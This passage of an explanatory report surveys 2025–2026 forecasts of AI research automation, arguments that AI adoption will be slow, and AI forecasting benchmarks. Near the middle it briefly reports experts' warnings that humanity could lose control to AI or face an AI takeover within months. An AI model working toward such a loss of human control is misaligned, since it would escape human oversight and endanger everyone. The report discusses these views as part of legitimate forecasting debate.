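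Kokotajlo chose his settings without first working out the results, and was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fitted their existing views. One person's guesses can agree for that reason alone, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

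The three authors' own forecasts in August were much further apart.

| Author | 10% chance of an AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for possible unknown mistakes in the model or a shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and put the chance of an AC by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%.

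### How the forecasts moved

The project began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which people slow it down. The authors drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

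The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the original year partly because changing it would have been annoying.

The table shows the median dates for automated coding. The April 2025 milestone was a superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than an AC.

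| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model gave AI less credit for speeding up research before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | The authors added uplift and revenue |

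The December revision came mostly from corrections to the model, and much less from new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In the old version, the authors had unintentionally assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a programming error had inflated the gains from partial automation. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, accounting for the computers needed for experiments added another, and other changes to the settings added a third.

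Critics took the later dates as an admission of failure. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that national policy rested on an idea unsupported by sound analysis.

The forecasts moved earlier again within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an AC would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

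In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. An AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

### The November update

METR's study of Anthropic moved the dates much more. METR had estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the story in AI 2027.

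The result depends on both of METR's figures, as the next table shows. The 1.4 in the second row is Toby Ord's estimate, and 1.3 and 3 are the ends of the range METR considers plausible.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, if it gets 80% of the credit | If it gets 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. A rough calculation shows why. With his settings, coding uplift would grow from 2 in August to about 2.5 in November. If progress depends on labour^0.3, as in the simple formula from the discussion of Anthropic's staff, making everyone 2.5 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. A factor of 1.7 would require researchers to be nearly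 six times as productive.

If METR is right, the AI Futures Project probably made too large a cut in December to its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding. The project has looked for the mistake in its model but reached no firm conclusion.

If Ord is right, the model may not need much correction. His estimate implies that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, close to what the rough calculation gives. It is also close to the prediction of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, according to Zvi, expected a factor of between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026.

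Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a SAR would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's effect on research per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
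| Use the full model, keeping only runs that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The four simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 because each extends a different measurement. The date in the third row also depends on how much AI helped in the past. It is December if staff reports of past productivity gains are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because its whole effect must then have appeared within twelve months, which makes the trend steeper. None of the four methods accounts for AI speeding up its own improvement from now on, which would make their dates earlier.

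The full model does allow for this, which is one reason it gives the earliest date. In the runs that matched the factor of 1.7, AI also usually started with better taste, already equal to a median researcher's in September 2026. Keeping only the runs that also had AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because AI's effect was growing more slowly in those runs.

February 2027 deserves the least weight of these dates. The model gave METR's result less than a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong, and keeping only the few runs that match the result does not correct any error in the model's structure. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, and thought the result had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. After seeing the result, the forecaster should be only about 35% confident in the model.

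The authors do not rely on that date either. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

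### titotal's criticism of the curve

The longest criticism of the April 2025 model came from a computational physicist writing as titotal, who argued that the authors had barely tested it against real data and that the shape of the curve largely determined its forecast. Two accelerating curves could fit the existing time horizons about equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors had also set the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes in every run, though METR's measurements were far less certain.

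The choice of curve strongly affects the forecast. If the first doubling of the horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at a minute or an hour.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally have allowed for uncertainty about it. But the authors find titotal's alternative less plausible and defend the idea of acceleration. They think an AI that can manage a 100-year task should find a 1,000-year task only a little harder, while going from one day to ten requires much more new skill. They also say that some of the criticisms helped with the new model.

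The main point of titotal's criticism was right. The AI Futures Project's own corrections later moved Lifland's modelled date by about five years, more than any evidence had. The uplift method answers part of the criticism, because it gives a reasonable date even with a steady exponential. But instead of an uncertain curve, it relies on an estimate of how much AI helps today, which is also uncertain.

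### How good AI's taste is

The November dates depend heavily on research taste, which is harder to measure than coding. In August the authors had early results from an unpublished test by P-Zero Research, an Australian group, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research tasks with checkable answers. Lifland assumed that AI's taste improves faster because of these results, and Halstead also drew on them.

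Matching experts on such a test may not mean much. When Wen and colleagues asked experts which of two research ideas had worked better, the experts did no better than chance. A test with checkable answers also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

Small differences in how fast AI's taste improves have large effects. If taste improved 30% faster than the December median, b would fall from 1.2 to 0.98. Each doubling would then take slightly less time than the last, so research would keep accelerating instead of slowing down. The authors disagreed by about that much in August, when Kokotajlo's estimate of the rate was 30% higher than Lifland's.

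### One company's evidence

METR's figures, the record of how much research AI does, the staff surveys and the benchmark index all come from Anthropic, so the simple methods confirm one another less strongly than their similar dates suggest. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, most of them would give dates that are too early.

The redactions also affect a crucial assumption, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. The Indian Express reports that METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further. A shortage of computers for experiments would be such a bottleneck, and it would delay a SAR.

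Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Naam points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than it does in AI 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That is later than most of the dates in the November update, though a target is not a forecast.

### Who changed their minds

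Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. He now worries that humanity could lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was once a leading advocate of the view that AI would take off gradually, gave a similar warning in November. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises his view as a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and he wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

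Ajeya Cotra of METR has also changed her views considerably. In 2020 her forecast, based on comparisons with the human brain, gave a median of 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She now says some of the evidence, taken at face value, would mean extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this community is small, and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Even within it, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. The article also quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report is missing too much, and Cotra wants far more and better evidence.

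Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly. He had already taken the companies' statements about their own progress seriously, and thinks anyone astonished by METR's report should have done so months earlier. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

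Mowshowitz's figure fits the evidence better than the authors' "likely". For a SAR to arrive in 2027, METR's estimate probably has to be about right, and AI's taste has to keep improving on problems that are hard to check as well as those that are easy to check. If the first condition has a 70% chance of holding, and the second has a 70% chance given the first, the chance of both is 49%. He would still be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed the work and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

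## The argument that AI will change decisions slowly

If an AI company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, hospitals will not necessarily let AI prescribe drugs in 2028. Sceptics of rapid change make two arguments that people often confuse, though either could be right without the other. The first is that institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, however good it is. The second is that today's AI lacks some ability that general intelligence needs.

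### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The best-known version of the first argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that anything on the scale of electricity is hardly normal. But the dispute is mostly about how quickly AI will change the world and whether people will stay in control.

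The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, making products and adopting those products. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to machine-learning researchers, splits adoption into two stages. The last column of the table comes from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same popular ideas |
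| Products | Coding agents | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps | Users need time to learn, and safety needs proof |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

Narayanan's main example of adaptation is the electric factory. At first, owners replaced only the steam engine, which did not work well. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power wherever it was needed, so the whole building could be laid out around an assembly line. This also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. He expects AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for employees to disappoint in the same way.

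AI is changing high-stakes decisions even more slowly. The Deep View quotes the essay's observation that insurers and criminal courts still predict risk with decades-old statistical techniques, largely because of safety. Hospitals also have reason to be careful, since Prospect reports that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real wards. Caution also slows the development of the technology itself. Self-driving cars improve by encountering unusual situations on real roads. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how this causes delays, because developers have to wait for failures to happen and people may not want to be test subjects.

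The third part of the argument is that more intelligence sometimes makes little difference. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, so a faster calculator wins easily. Medical research is limited by what anybody knows. A cleverer scientist might choose a better drug to test, but would still have to wait five years to learn whether it prevents heart attacks over that time. Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks are less like chess, and they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events.

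They conclude that the largest effects of AI will take decades, that people and organisations will remain in charge, and that a growing share of every job will be specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. If they are right, AI will inform many important decisions in medicine, law and finance in the years up to 2031 but seldom make them alone.

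### What the authors have written in 2026

They have applied the argument to particular jobs in essays listed in their newsletter's index, *At a glance*. In February they wrote that AI would not automatically make legal services cheaper, and in June that it had not replaced software engineers and would not. An essay in August reported two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

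In May, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledged a limit to this argument in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*: slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to reorganise. They would rely on stronger defences across society instead. The same month, they criticised Google for poorly documenting its claim that AI agents had built an operating system for $916, but acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

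Their claim about adoption has not changed, but their wording on AI that improves itself has become more cautious. The original essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. A month later they wrote that they could be wrong about self-improvement and called for early warning systems. In his July talk, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as the example. He added that he was not very worried about it, since no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

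### Learning on the job

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Narayanan about why companies have been slow to use AI. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025), he wrote that the largest American companies had held back because they found it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had the same trouble himself after spending perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast.

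He thought the missing ability was continual learning. An employee who struggles with a task in January does it better in June, having learned what the boss dislikes and which shortcuts fail. But a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends. If one user coaches it through an unfamiliar job, the next user has to start again.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also noted that AI companies were paying other firms to build practice environments that taught models, one skill at a time, to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this effort would be wasted if a system that learned like a person were close. He still expected AGI within a decade or two. His argument has a gap, because a skill trained into a model once is available to every copy. A company could plausibly automate a great deal of office work this way without solving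 continual learning.

That route works only if people can build practice tasks for the skills that matter, or if practice on one kind of task improves performance on others. According to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, many people hoped in early 2025 that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, and they predicted a later arrival for AGI when it seemed not to. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

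Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Mowshowitz lists him among those who moved their dates earlier after METR's study of Anthropic.

### Reliable agents and models of the world

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away, and that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. Many of them concerned agents, which he thought were too unreliable to employ. He had led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, where each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much effort as the one before. Agents need high reliability for long tasks because errors build up. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, it can take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

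Twyman reports in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* that two months later Karpathy tried the newest coding agents and described an earthquake in his profession, with programmers themselves writing less and less of the code. His tone had changed greatly about programming, where agents can test their own work and recover from mistakes, but he gave no new date for AGI. Other evidence still supports his original complaint. Naam notes that the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario projected.

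Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models learn too little from text about how the world behaves. He thinks AI needs a "world model" that predicts the result of each possible action, so that the system can compare plans. Small children learn to make such predictions, for example that a cup pushed off a table will fall. Predicting consequences is the first part of any decision, so if LeCun is right, this weakness would affect planning in general as well as robots.

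He has not moderated his view. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds world models, and he co-wrote the 2026 paper on "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which urges researchers to pursue specialised systems that learn quickly instead of AGI. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the claim that language models cannot reason through long, unfamiliar problems. They provide little evidence about physical prediction, because writing a proof does not require predicting how objects behave.

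### More code, but not many more programs

Both arguments imply that large gains on individual tasks will lead to smaller gains in useful results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools, and compared their later activity. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

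| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also looked at four app stores. New apps had multiplied since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not increased. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

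The researchers explain the shrinkage by weak links. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean no substitution at all. In a simplified version with one human stage and equal weights,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where an elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. If code and human work both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. Output can grow further only if people review faster or AI takes over the reviewing.

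This doesn't settle which argument is right. People may review the code because AI still makes too many mistakes, as Patel and Karpathy would expect, or because companies have not learned to organise the work differently, as Narayanan would expect. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Narayanan speculates that AI will shift much of the industry towards such software, a change that public releases would not show.

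Other figures also fit the pattern of quick early adoption and slow adaptation. GitHub launched the first widely used AI coding assistant in June 2022. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were writing about a third of new software functions with AI's help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Across the economy, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to Narayanan's slides. His figures imply that AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, which would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

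A better way to separate the two explanations is to look at cases where one of them hardly applies. OpenAI's researchers are keen to use AI and need no regulator's permission, yet their agents failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which points to missing ability. Radiology points to the other explanation, since Narayanan says that employment there should keep growing for decades even though nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists beat AI.

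### Research that does not wait for customers

AI companies can use their own models as soon as they have trained them, without selling a product or waiting for hospitals and courts to change their rules. If AI speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, slow adoption elsewhere doesn't have to delay the next model. Any ability that AI still lacks might also arrive sooner, because more research would go into developing it.

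Kapoor and Narayanan answer that research also has bottlenecks. Some abilities may require data from people or real-world practice, computing power is limited, and researchers who concentrate on popular ideas can miss more important ones. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would accelerate without limit, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could be two or three times as fast for several years, which would be enough to make many forecasts wrong.

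Even so, laws and workforces don't change just because a model improves. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then quickly transform society. METR's evidence supports the first. It bears on the third only indirectly, since better AI could remove the need for some human checks and help new firms organise around AI from the start, so that change would depend less on old firms adapting.

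### What would prove each claim wrong

An AI would disprove the claim about ability if it spent six months in an ordinary job, learned from its mistakes without its developer retraining it, and became as dependable as an experienced employee. Higher scores on checkable tests would not be enough, because nobody in this debate denies that training works on those. High revenue would not be enough either, because companies can earn it from tasks AI already does well. Disproving LeCun's version would take different evidence, such as a language model that plans well in unfamiliar physical situations.

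None of this would refute the claim about spread. It would be refuted if institutions handed important decisions to AI, and reorganised around doing so, within a few years of AI becoming good enough at them. AI solving a Millennium problem would not be evidence either way, and disappointing models don't support the claim. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after the release of GPT-5, which many people found underwhelming. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called this reaction strange, because their argument does not need progress to stall.

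The same guide acknowledges that its worldview can seem almost tautological, which makes it hard to refute. A forecast of change over decades is also hard to disprove by 2031. Software offers the earliest test, because coding agents are already good and programmers adopted them quickly, while Narayanan says the adaptation stage there has barely begun. If most software firms reorganized around AI by 2031, and software releases and use grew as fast as the amount of code, an estimate based on the 40 years factories took to adapt to electricity would look much too slow.

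## Predicting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow change includes a prediction about forecasting world events that can already be checked against results. When they made the prediction in 2025, AI was well behind the best human forecasters. By the summer of 2026, AI had roughly caught up, at least on questions that somebody else had written and that were settled within a few months.

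### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so judging a forecaster takes many questions and a scoring rule. The usual rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Two imaginary forecasters show how the score works.

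| Question | Outcome | Maya's forecast | Squared error | Tom's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the president win re-election? | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will oil end the year above $100? | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will the two sides sign a ceasefire by June? | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.047 | | 0.124 |

Tom came closer on two of the three questions but has the worse score, because squaring makes a large miss count heavily. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Forecasters also gain nothing by exaggerating. A person who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

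A Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can get close to zero, a perfect score, on questions that are easy enough. Comparing forecasters fairly requires giving them the same questions or adjusting their scores for difficulty.

### How an AI forecasting system works

Most AI forecasting systems are ordinary language models inside a program that organises the research. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two successful designs in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI gave its Grok model web search and a tool for running code, had it make eight forecasts, and averaged them. The company Cassi AI built a system that writes sub-questions, searches for material on them, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces a final figure. If a forecasting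 site or prediction market (where people bet on events) gives a very different probability for the same question, a model reconsiders the forecast.

Averaging forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. Suppose two forecasts give 60% and 80% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

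In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used three sub-agents, cited 212 sources and answered 7% after five minutes, for $8. Its reasoning was that four things all had to happen: a treatment had to work against more than 200 viruses, reach the market in time and gain public acceptance, and someone had to measure the result. Four conditions with a 50% chance each would give about 6%. A rival system from Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5% to 10%. All of these forecasts may be wrong, and they can't be checked until 2040.

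A professional forecaster who works with Preseen thinks AI's main advantage is that it doesn't have to take shortcuts (Telling the Future, 2026). It can look up how often similar things have happened before (the base rate) for almost every part of a forecast. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The system can do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week.

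The accuracy of a model's forecasts depends heavily on the news it retrieves. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model called EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles it had retrieved mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. Part of that gap must come from the questions themselves, because journalists are more likely to mention an outcome that is already likely. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that more news made forecasts worse in some subjects, because models gave too much weight to rumours and recent events or lost track of how the question defined its terms.

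### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests forecasts of events that have not happened yet, so no AI can have memorised the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are generated from templates using records such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025 the best model's Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Early in 2026 the institute's staff expected AI to match superforecasters that November.

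It happened about four months sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

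The human scores in the comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though teamwork and updating account for much of their accuracy. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October update pointed out a bias in the other direction, because the human score is the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members.

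Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems mostly copy market prices. ForecastBench shows every participant, human or AI, the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how a forecaster who copied that price would score on the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. On this index, always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

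| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so the suspicion is reasonable for most AI systems, which would have done better by copying the market. Cassi must be adding something, unless it was lucky. Dominus argues that luck is less of a worry because the institute had singled out Cassi beforehand. But the institute chose Cassi because it was top of the same leaderboard, and luck may have helped put it there.

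### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a better-controlled comparison in a series called FutureEval. When it announced the series in February 2026, it projected that well-known models running a standard prompt could pass its ordinary users by April 2026 and its Pros, forecasters it selects for their track records, by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Purpose-built systems, which Metaculus calls bots, were already ahead of those models.

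The spring round is the subject of Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten Pros and ten bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus had picked the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared ones could not get them into the team. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus then pooled each team's answers and scored each yes-or-no question as

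100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
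| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

The summer scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The summer interval is a rough calculation from the reported p-value of 0.935. It is wide enough that either team could be several points better.

The best individual forecasters are still human. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Pooling brings the bots closer to the Pros if the pool excludes weak bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12. General-purpose models seem to be ahead of Metaculus's February projection. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in November that these models were only about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of the year.

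### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the competition had hundreds of entrants and included questions on the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

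The win attracted more attention than FutureEval but is weaker evidence. The forecaster in Telling the Future calls such wins "exhibition results". The humans who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. If ten equally good forecasters compete and four of them are AI systems, an AI wins 40% of the time. Rankings also change a good deal between seasons. Only two of the ten humans who did best in spring were in the top ten partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th. The Cup also rewards whoever stays closest to the answer for longest, which favors a system that can keep updating its forecasts without tiring.

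Companies also point to their trading profits. One of Preseen's founders reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and FutureSearch reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 portfolio there. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* adds that hedge funds are among the quickest buyers of such systems. The profit figures are the companies' own claims, and people who lose money seldom announce it. Even if the claims are accurate, AI could make these profits without forecasting better than the best humans, because it can check hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced bet. The Preseen founder told Alexander that he could not repeat the gain because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

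### Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The website AI Snake Oil quotes a prediction that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction was made with particular confidence about teams of people using simple automated tools. FutureEval comes close to testing this, because the Pros can work as a team and top forecasters already use AI for research. The bots have matched the Pros but haven't beaten them, so the prediction has held so far.

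The results refute the stronger claim that trained people would stay clearly ahead, though Narayanan and Kapoor did not make that claim. The forecaster in Telling the Future wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but has since changed position. Language models lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from experience, but careful analysis seems to make up for more of this than the forecaster expected.

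FutureEval could also miss a small advantage for AI. Many of its questions concern business or science, and scores vary so much between questions that reliably detecting a true advantage of two points would take roughly 650 questions. A two-point advantage is like giving a 51% chance instead of 50% to something that happens.

Whether AI will pull ahead of human forecasters depends on how much of the future can be predicted. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasting methods, suspects that people are already near the limit. The study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical formulas by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box-office takings. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable, for example with salary caps. Metaculus's Pro forecasters improve on guessing 50% by about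 0.13 Brier points on the site's questions, while markets on sport improve on it by 0.04. Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

Even Alexander expects gains that sound modest. He estimates that when a market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. The higher figure assumes that human forecasters are as far from perfect as human chess champions are. A gain of that size would make a trader a lot of money but would rarely change a minister's decision.

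Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about accuracy, but AI may change decisions more by making forecasts cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. At $8 and five minutes per AI forecast, people can afford to ask about every option they are considering.

### What a decision needs from a forecast

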